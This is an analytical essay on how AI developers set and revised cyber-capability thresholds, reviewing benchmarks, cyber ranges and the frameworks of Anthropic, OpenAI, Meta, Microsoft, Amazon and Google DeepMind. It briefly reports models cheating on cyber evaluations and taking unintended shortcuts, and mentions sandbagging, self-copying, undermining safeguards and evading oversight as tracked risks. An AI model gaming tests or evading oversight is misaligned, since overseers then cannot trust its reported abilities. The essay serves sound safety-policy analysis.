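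Public tests also leak into training data, so a model may be remembering an answer rather than working it out. The clearest example came later, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Models also cheat, and the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without the skill being tested, although an ability to find shortcuts could also help it hack.

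Leaked answers, planted flaws and absent defenders make a model look more dangerous than it is, while small budgets, weak tools and too few attempts make it look less dangerous. Because these errors go in both directions, a developer can't correct for them by adjusting every score by a fixed amount, and has to study what happened in individual runs.

### How puzzle tests lost their use

Easy tests are useful as long as models fail them. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 1 percent of professional-level puzzles. Despite the puzzles' flaws, this was strong evidence that it could not break into a defended company by itself, because real intrusions are generally harder. Once a model passes, the same test supports almost no conclusion, since the model may be barely able to solve the puzzles or may be capable of far more.

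That change took place during 2025. OpenAI reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. With only 24 percent of the challenges left unsolved, the test could not have recorded another gain of that size. Part of the gain may have come from OpenAI building the second model specially for programming. Claude models' scores on Cybench had roughly doubled since February, to 89 percent. These tests could still rank weaker models, but they were becoming less useful for showing that the best models were safely below a dangerous level.

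Testers replaced the puzzles with simulated networks, and models soon began to solve those too. The AI Security Institute's best-known ranges give the following picture. The first two results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the last from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Range | What the model must do | Results |
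|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts (spring 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | Complete a 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts (spring 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Break into a hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none (December 2026) |

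The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps to address the main objection to earlier tests. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and the network followed many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths that nobody had planted for them. The institute had spent five months on the range and, according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

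The results also show that a short time limit can hide a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures, yet many criminal groups could easily spend two days and a few hundred dollars on an attack. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the median fell to 15.4 hours and $168.

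Even a test on this range differs from a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring ability but means the scores don't show what a member of the public could get the model to do. A skeptic could still argue that a good security team would have caught the model, but nobody can now cite Zero Energy as evidence that these models are unable to break into a hardened network.

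The pace of improvement also complicates thresholds, because developers have to allow for progress between rounds of tests. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. Over six months, the first estimate implies tasks about 1.7 times as long and the second about 2.4 times. A safety margin based on the first would have been too small within a single testing cycle, though still better than none, and a developer could have widened it in February.

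### What the Frontier Model Forum recommended

The Forum's February 2026 report is the fullest account of how developers proposed to cope with these problems. It describes one problem that affects cyber more than other dangers. As defenders patch old flaws and attackers find new ones, an ability that looks advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. Several members define their thresholds by attacks on "hardened" or well-protected targets, but they have reached little agreement on what counts as good protection.

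The Frontier Model Forum advises companies not to rely on any single test. They should combine several kinds of evidence and look especially at whether a model does five things significantly better than the tools people already have:

- planning an attack, including gathering information about the target
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining more access inside a system and moving through it
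- attacking a hardened target from start to finish without human help

It also suggests a way around some of the measurement problem. A company could use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need a closer look, then compare each of those with a reference model. It is easier to establish that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one than to establish how many real companies it could break into. The comparison can show when an old argument for a model's safety no longer holds, though it can't show that the model is dangerous.

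Combined evidence still requires someone to interpret it, and the Forum concedes that it remains unclear which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Its members have not settled on common tests either. Together they cite nine benchmarks, but only two appear on more than one company's list, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether a model that finds zero-days but fails on a cyber range is dangerous.

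The Forum still presented these problems as reasons to improve thresholds rather than do without them. The other members listed in its table, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind (which built its own suite of cyber tests), had adopted cyber thresholds despite the same uncertainty.

### Why doubt led to safeguards for weapons

Anthropic's testing for biological weapons risk is the best comparison, because that risk was similarly hard to measure. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 covers probing by experts, long virology tasks, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the most important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Anthropic kept the option to relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was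 below the threshold.

Nine months later, when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. By November 2025, models were doing similarly well on cyber puzzles. Anthropic responded to the ambiguity in biology by putting safeguards in place, but for cyber it continued to test and publish.

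The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to measure than cyber ability, which developers can test by counting how often a model breaks into a test network. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a major cause. To judge this second condition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI help, which nobody can observe, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" but kept it.

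Uncertainty about weapons risks led Anthropic to take precautions largely because it had written a rule requiring them. No rule required it to act on doubts about a model's hacking ability, however serious they became. Difficulty of measurement can't by itself explain the missing cyber threshold, since the same difficulty led to precautions wherever a threshold existed.

The timing weakens this explanation further. In October 2024, the models were failing puzzles much easier than a real intrusion, so Anthropic could have adopted a threshold and shown fairly convincingly that its models were below it. Measurement became a serious obstacle only as scores rose during 2025, which was also when a threshold would have begun to matter.

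A threshold also gives a company a reason to pay for better tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's biological weapons risk in trials with human participants, while the Forum's list shows only puzzles and ranges for the model's cyber tests. Three months later, Anthropic cut back its cyber testing of Claude Opus 4.1, citing the lack of a threshold. So although uncertainty about cyber was a reason for keeping it on the watch list, the watch list also caused some of that uncertainty.

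The different treatment is better explained by the consequences of misjudging whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related information and expected them to add only moderate computing costs. Cyber filters would interfere with many more honest users. Suppose, with invented figures, that weapons safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $20 billion in expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.1 percent. If cyber safeguards cost $500 million and would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, that chance has to exceed 10 percent. A company that put the chance at 5 percent in both cases would sensibly add the weapons safeguards and wait for more evidence about hacking.

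Anthropic has not published a calculation like this, and the argument depends on the other two reasons, dual use and limited harm. The difficulty of measuring cyber ability would only make the company unsure of the probability. Even with these figures, it would be more sensible to set a cyber threshold that demands stronger evidence before safeguards apply than to set none. For instance, Anthropic could have required safeguards once a model completed a realistic intrusion without help, and accepted the risk of acting somewhat late.

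Since 2026, Anthropic has had less reason to wait for a good test. It acknowledges in its current policy that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy still lists thresholds for weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, and asks developers for a strong overall argument that the risk is under control. Those thresholds also commit the company to less than the 2024 ones did, so a poorly drawn cyber threshold would have had milder consequences for it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber, and it treated that doubt as a reason to act before it had finished testing.

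## 2025: OpenAI rewrites its cyber threshold and other developers publish theirs

Like Anthropic, every other developer faced the problems of dual use, doubts about severity and weak tests. Even so, in the first four months of 2025, OpenAI rewrote its cyber threshold and kept it binding, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first cyber thresholds.

### How OpenAI chose which dangers to track

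On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the Beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2, which sorts dangers into two groups. Tracked Categories have thresholds that oblige the company to add safeguards. Research Categories are dangers it studies without thresholds. Cyber meets some of the five criteria for a Tracked Category more comfortably than others:

- Plausible: a model could do work that now requires scarce experts, so that attackers can run many more attacks.
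- Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for that harm. This is the weakest part of the case, since many cyber tests in early 2025 were still puzzles with a planted flaw.
- Severe: no past cyberattack had come close to OpenAI's bar, so the case depends on attacks on military or industrial systems, or on the total damage from a great many smaller ones.
- Net new: ransomware is old, but ransomware at a hundredth of what it cost with the tools of about 2021 would count as new.
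- Instantaneous or irremediable: a blackout qualifies because its victims feel it at once, even if engineers restore the power the next day.

OpenAI took the criteria partly from Meta, which had published four of them in February, and added one, measurability. The new criterion gave OpenAI an explicit reason to stop tracking any danger it could not test for properly, but it still tracked cyber. That decision took a generous view of the available tests and was the opposite of what Anthropic had concluded six months earlier.

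OpenAI did use the criteria to remove other dangers. It dropped persuasion from the framework and put five subjects in the Research Categories: acting alone over long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, self-copying and survival, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons had been in a category with thresholds under the Beta, but OpenAI moved them because it could not fully study them outside a classified setting.

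For the Research Categories, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, improve its tests and publish summaries where feasible, roughly what Anthropic had promised for cyber. It also promised that its Safety Advisory Group would periodically review the findings and consider whether they justified changing the framework. OpenAI was moving dangers onto what was in effect a watch list, but it kept cyber among the three Tracked Categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement.

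### The new High and Critical levels

OpenAI kept the names of its top two levels but changed most of the wording. The main differences from OpenAI's 2023 definitions are these:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High: general test | None | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations |
| High: finding flaws | Demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws |
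| High: running attacks | Carries out a whole operation without human help when given a detailed strategy | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical: finding flaws | Builds zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects | Builds them in many hardened, critical real-world systems |
| Critical: running attacks | Devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal | Unchanged |

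In 2025 it became easier for a model to reach the High level by finding flaws. The 2023 framework required a rare and valuable exploit, while the 2025 version required only a flaw that mattered in practice. A model could also reach High by carrying out a whole operation, and the targets for this became easier, since "reasonably hardened" is a lower standard than "hardened". But OpenAI no longer mentioned a human supplying the strategy. If that means the model has to plan the operation itself, this second route became harder.

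The High threshold also became vaguer. OpenAI gave no example of an operationally relevant flaw or a reasonably hardened target, and didn't explain how much of a bottleneck a model must remove. It planned to set "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a level, but the framework contains none for cyber.

The change to Critical corrected a mistake. Half of the 2023 definition required a model to find exploits of every severity in all software, which no model was ever likely to do. The new wording, "many" critical systems, is at least attainable. OpenAI overlooked one passage, which still describes the danger at this level as exploits "for all software".

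OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. Neither had ever held back a release. But Medium was the only level OpenAI had defined by how much faster a human attacker could work with the model's help, which is relevant to the main criticism of the new threshold.

### Large help that stops short of automation

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the High level for cyber "pretty vague" and objected that it requires "automating". He argued that models might make human hackers far more productive before they could automate an attack, and that this would already be frightening. He thought the Critical level was extremely high.

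Suppose five skilled criminals break into two companies a month. With a new model they break into twenty, but one of them still picks each target, approves each important step and takes over when the model gets stuck. An assessor who looked only for end-to-end automation would rate the model below High, even though it had helped the group increase its break-ins tenfold.

OpenAI's wording allows another reading. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling, "including by" automating operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. "Including" suggests that a model can qualify in other ways, and a shortage of skilled labor is surely a bottleneck. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk of cyber offense partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which plainly covers help to people, but this description of the risk doesn't change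 the threshold. Under the 2025 wording, an assessor could defend either answer about the five criminals, which supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about vagueness even if he read "automating" too strictly.

The Beta would not have prevented this model's release either, because a tenfold gain in productivity met its definition of Medium, and OpenAI could release Medium models. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the published rating from which outsiders would have learned that human attackers were getting substantial help.

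### What OpenAI must do at each level

If a model reaches High for cyber, OpenAI must secure it against theft during development, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and add safeguards against the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. Cyber is the only Tracked Category in which the High level has that last requirement. Stein-Perlman also noticed this, but he was unsure whether the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. Under the Beta, a High model kept inside the company needed little beyond tighter security.

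OpenAI may defend its misuse safeguards by claiming that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It may combine these claims. Its staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

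Stein-Perlman objected that these words set no specific standard. A filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9 percent might each be sufficient, depending on who is judging. He did welcome OpenAI's plan to test each safeguard directly. Under the Beta, OpenAI was to check its safeguards by rerunning the ability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. A model that refuses would score low on those tests, even if a user could trick it into helping with a slightly reworded request.

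OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a model at the Critical level, so the framework requires it to halt further development of any such model until it does. But OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, so it may have written the rule partly as a placeholder.

Version 2 gave forecasts less weight than the Beta had. The Beta's limits on release and development applied as soon as OpenAI predicted that a model would reach the relevant level. Under version 2, OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold. Stein-Perlman preferred the earlier approach and wanted a safety margin for abilities that the tests had missed.

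### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this. It may adjust its requirements only in the same area of capability.

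The clause suits cyber well, since blocking misuse of one model achieves less once attackers can download an equally capable one. But if the rival's model has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise to stay more protective with even a weak filter. The main restraint is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Rival models can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging that part of the assessment publicly. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause because it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but he did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals.

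### Meta's three cyber outcomes

Most of the other new thresholds came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft, Meta and fourteen other companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) started from disasters to prevent and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. It argued that abilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to avoid stay much the same. Three of those outcomes concern cyber, and Meta later reworded all of them in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*:

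| Outcome | February 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best practice, such as full patching | A much cheaper or easier attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can patch them | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, with the same scale of harm |
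| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from long-running scams | The same scale of harm from scams, fraud or extortion |

Meta used threat scenarios to make the outcomes more concrete. In Cyber 1, a model breaks into a company's network, moves through it, and steals or ransoms the company's most important secrets, either in a short time or for much less than the service costs on the black market. In Cyber 2, the model finds flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find on average. In Cyber 3, it runs whole scams such as "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust before taking their savings. No other company's cyber thresholds covered fraud this directly.

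Meta's 2025 framework used these scenarios to sort models into three risk levels. A model that gave significant uplift toward a scenario was High risk, and Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it was Critical, and Meta had to stop developing it. Any other model was Moderate, and Meta could release it. The High rule mattered more at Meta than it would have elsewhere, because Meta planned to keep releasing models openly and could not recall one after release.

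The word "uniquely" made the Critical level very hard to reach, because Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. Read literally, if two companies each had a model that could take over a well-defended network, neither model met that definition. Meta also measured uplift against existing resources, including existing AI models, so each dangerous model that a rival released made Meta's own look less dangerous. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023.

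Meta could also move a model from Critical to High without making it any safer. If the model could carry out a scenario but Meta found that other obstacles to a catastrophe remained, Meta would add those obstacles to the framework as new scenarios and could then reclassify the model. This allowed Meta to change the threshold after a model had met it, though the rule is defensible because breaking into one company is not a catastrophe. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* judged the cyber thresholds "very high" and the mitigations unpromising.

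The later version fixed part of this. Meta now looked for models that could "substantially contribute" to a scenario and compared them with what attackers could do without frontier AI. For Cyber 1, the target needed only typical security for its kind. These changes made the thresholds easier to reach, though a new requirement for large-scale casualties or significant financial loss made them harder to reach. The short instruction at Critical changed from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", and at High from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". This was a smaller retreat than the wording suggests, because the first version already allowed Meta to proceed once it had reduced the risk enough.

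### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Four months after Anthropic's watch-list entry took effect, Microsoft used very similar language to set a threshold. Its definition of High, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, includes two of the same examples, new chains of zero-day exploits and complex malware. A model is High if it gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. It is Critical if it gives an unskilled attacker meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert carry out effective new attacks on hardened targets. Both levels cover help to people, so the five criminals' tenfold gain would be harder to overlook than under OpenAI's definition.

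At either level, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that reduce the risk to Medium or Low before release. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it must pause development and deployment. Executives make the final release decision after considering an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Microsoft directly tested a model's hacking ability only if the model first did exceptionally well on general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. This saved effort on weaker models, but it could miss one that someone had trained specifically to hack. The company hoped to replace the screening with more direct tests as these improved.

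Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) kept the company's description of the cyber danger but changed its procedure for assessing models. Microsoft now screened any model covered by frontier AI laws in the European Union, California or New York, instead of choosing models based on its own expectations and a computing threshold. It also stopped requiring a full reassessment at least every six months and promised one only after a material change in a model's risk.

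Amazon set a single threshold for each danger. Its cyber threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is material uplift that would let someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* calls this a Critical Capability Threshold, and the company treats it as a condition of release. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed Amazon's Nova Premier model against the thresholds for weapons, cyber and automated AI research, using automated tests, expert attempts to elicit dangerous behavior, and uplift studies. The Forum listed the same cyber threshold in January 2026.

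xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved more slowly. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements* (2025) lists its framework as a draft, and by December METR listed a finished Risk Management Framework.

### How much the thresholds cost

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all wrote cyber thresholds while admitting or working around the difficulties that Anthropic cited. OpenAI made cyber a Tracked Category in the same sentence that described cyber ability as useful for both attack and defense. Meta conceded that evaluation science could not provide definitive numbers for uplift and left the final judgment to senior staff. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible while the field was young. Dual use and weak tests therefore did not prevent developers from writing thresholds, although they probably made these thresholds vaguer.

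One objection is that a vague threshold is easy to write when nobody expects a model to reach it. Meta noted that the outcomes in its framework did not reflect what its models could currently do. OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cyber. Meta gave professional-level hacking puzzles as an example of the skill needed for Cyber 1, and OpenAI's o1 had failed most such puzzles a few months earlier.

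The expected cost of a threshold depends on how likely a model is to reach it. If cyber safeguards would cost a company $500 million and there is a 2 percent chance that it will need them in the next year, the threshold's expected cost is $10 million. If the chance rises to 60 percent, the same threshold has an expected cost of $300 million. The situation in early 2025 was much closer to the first case. Companies had to pay for tests and staff, but they had little reason to expect that the cyber rule would soon delay a product.

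This makes the four frameworks weaker evidence that the companies would have accepted a demanding rule. It also makes Anthropic's choice harder to explain by the demands of a threshold, since a threshold would have required little of Anthropic too in October 2024. Anthropic may have expected to reach a cyber threshold sooner than Meta, Microsoft or Amazon would. But OpenAI was also near the frontier and sold coding models, and it kept its threshold.

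OpenAI's framework began to bind in another area within three months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon reach High for biological weapons, and that in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. This was some evidence that OpenAI would apply the rule when a model approached a threshold. Its cyber threshold, by contrast, went more than two years without holding back a release.

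## Google DeepMind's cyber levels and the alerts Gemini models set off

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in Google DeepMind's warning system in 2025, before any OpenAI model had reached OpenAI's own cyber threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro later set off the alert too. Google concluded each time that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL), but it rewrote the definition of that level partway through this series of alerts.

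### Three versions of the cyber levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) kept two cyber levels but restated them in terms of cost. A model reached the autonomy level if attackers could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organizations with limited security. It reached the uplift level if it gave significant help with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". The company's concern had shifted from amateurs carrying out sophisticated attacks, its focus in 2024, to fairly well-resourced groups that might attack critical businesses or national infrastructure more often if it cost them less.

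A tenfold reduction is a demanding test, because a single stage that the model can't help with may keep the whole attack expensive. In this invented example, the model makes three of the four stages ten times cheaper:

| Stage of the attack | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Building the attack tools | $400,000 | $40,000 |
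| Getting in and moving through the network | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Staying hidden while stealing the data | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $280,000 |

The cost of the whole attack falls by a factor of only 3.6, so the model is below the uplift level. Even if the first three stages were free, the cost would fall by a factor of only five.

The company replaced this test seven months later. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches the uplift level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's dangerous model does not reduce the uplift attributed to Gemini.

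The new test considers harm, which is closer to what people care about than attackers' costs. In the example, the 3.6-fold saving might lead 60 more gangs to carry out an attack that does $100 million of damage each time, or $6 billion in total. A tenfold saving on an attack that only two governments want to carry out might add much less harm. But the test is harder to check, because Google puts no figure on "severe". Its assessors also have to estimate how many extra attacks there would be and how much damage they would do, as well as how much the model saves each attacker.

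Google also dropped the autonomy level, without giving a reason in the document. Cheap attacks on poorly defended organizations now count only if they qualify as high-impact and the expected harm is severe. In autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported AI-assisted attacks that good security practice would mostly have prevented. Those attacks are much closer to what the dropped level covered.

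The same revision removed the provision for a pause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said the company "would" pause or add protocols if safeguards weren't ready. Version 2.0 said only that the company's plan "may" involve a hold, and version 3.0 has no such sentence. However, version 3.0 was stricter about release. Once a model had reached a CCL, an internal body had to approve a safety case, an argument that the company had reduced the risk to an appropriate level, before any release outside Google. Version 2.0 had required this only before general availability. In the safety case, Google may take into account that rival models are just as capable and less well protected.

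Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) kept the wording of the cyber level but raised the security recommended for a model's weights from level 2, on a scale from the research institute RAND, to "Security Level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks, mock attacks by expert teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google's reason for not recommending a higher level is that automated defense and social adaptation might limit the harm from a stolen model. Google is using the dual-use argument to justify moderate security for a model past the threshold, whereas Anthropic used it to help explain why it had no threshold.

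### No tracked level for cyber

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google doesn't have to write a safety case, but it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders.

Google set one TCL for CBRN weapons and another for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. It set none for cyber, so no cyber result can trigger these duties. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as tracking some risks earlier and raising the security standard for misuse, and only the second change applies to cyber.

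Google may add TCLs for other risks later. The discarded autonomy level would be an obvious first choice, because automated attacks on weakly defended organizations could do significant harm without reaching a severe scale.

### How an alert works

Google runs its early-warning tests on a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate what an attacker could build around it. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or has improved materially. Since April 2026, Google must also believe that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk before it repeats the assessment.

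Google DeepMind then compares the results with the alert threshold, which must be set further below the critical capability level (CCL) when models improve faster. Suppose that a model reaches the CCL when it solves 10 of 13 hard tasks, and that models typically gain three tasks between assessments. An alert at seven would give enough warning. If the typical gain doubles to six tasks, a model that scores six sets off no alert, yet its successor may score 12. The company would have to lower the alert to four. Google reserves the right to adjust the threshold or test more often if models improve faster than it expected.

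After an alert, staff judge how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they conclude that the model has reached the CCL, it needs a safety case before release. If they can't rule that out, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 over weapons risks.

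Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was quite far from the CCL, the plan could instead add further tests. Since version 3.1, the plan may change the alert threshold itself, provided the risk remains acceptable. Google's change log does not list this change separately, although it mentions "more detail on our risk management process". The framework also became less clear about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review and approve a response plan, but later versions refer only to the "appropriate governance function".

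### Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's current cyber tests grew out of a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2025 for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities. They looked for stages of an attack that take people a lot of resources but could take few with AI, because help with a stage that already takes few resources changes little. The risks they considered included more skilled attackers, faster and more numerous attacks, and systems that attack by themselves. They proposed seven typical attack chains, from which testers could work out the skills an attacker needs.

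Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes how the company applied the idea by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage, worms and attacks on infrastructure. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google had removed the tenfold cost test from its framework two months earlier, but its testers were still trying to estimate how much a model would save an attacker.

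Google's cyber tests covered four skills: researching a target, building attack tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. With an outside partner, Google developed 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Each challenge tested a single task that tends to slow attackers down, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists these 50 alongside an older set of 13 in-house puzzles, 13 from the training platform Hack The Box and three flaw-detection tests. Google had retired its other cyber tests by November because they revealed little beyond what the newer challenges did.

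The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the difficulty, and needed only one success to solve it. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 with shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both after reading the transcripts and judging that the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

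Google had expected models to outgrow these challenges, so it had already developed 13 harder ones with the same partner. Each simulates a complete attack. The model might have to research the target, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google treated this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Outside testers found the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions), but struggled with hard ones.

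Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 is good evidence that it could not run a sophisticated attack alone, especially if it had close to 200 attempts at each challenge. The score is weaker evidence about uplift, which the CCL is supposed to measure. A model that completes four stages of an attack and fails the fifth scores zero, but a skilled criminal could do the fifth stage and leave the rest to the model. The 11 solved challenges suggest that the model could help such a person a great deal. Google may have had good reasons to think the model would still save attackers too little to cause severe harm, since its specialists had estimated the cost of each stage. But its account of the cyber results gives scores, with no estimate of the savings that an outsider could compare with the CCL.

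The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stronger at hacking. According to its model card, as quoted by the regulatory analysis site ConductAtlas, it had again reached the alert threshold but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Google continued to apply safeguards.

None of the four models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber CCL, so Google did not need a cyber safety case to release any of them. The alerts still led Google to deploy safeguards as a precaution, and it judged that these substantially reduced the risk from Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's watch-list entry did not require a comparable response to a worrying cyber result.

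### The Gemini 4 models

Google released its next generation more cautiously. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model on September 30 as one for coding, office work and cyber defense. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a select group of trusted defenders would get it first, through the Fairwind Program. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

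Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks later. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that defenders again received the model first.

These restrictions do not show that either model had reached the cyber CCL. Google can add safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, and it had done so since the earlier alerts. A company might also give defenders access first to a model well below the CCL, because finding flaws early is still useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the CCL assessment separately from the trusted-access program, and includes tests of how well the cyber safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

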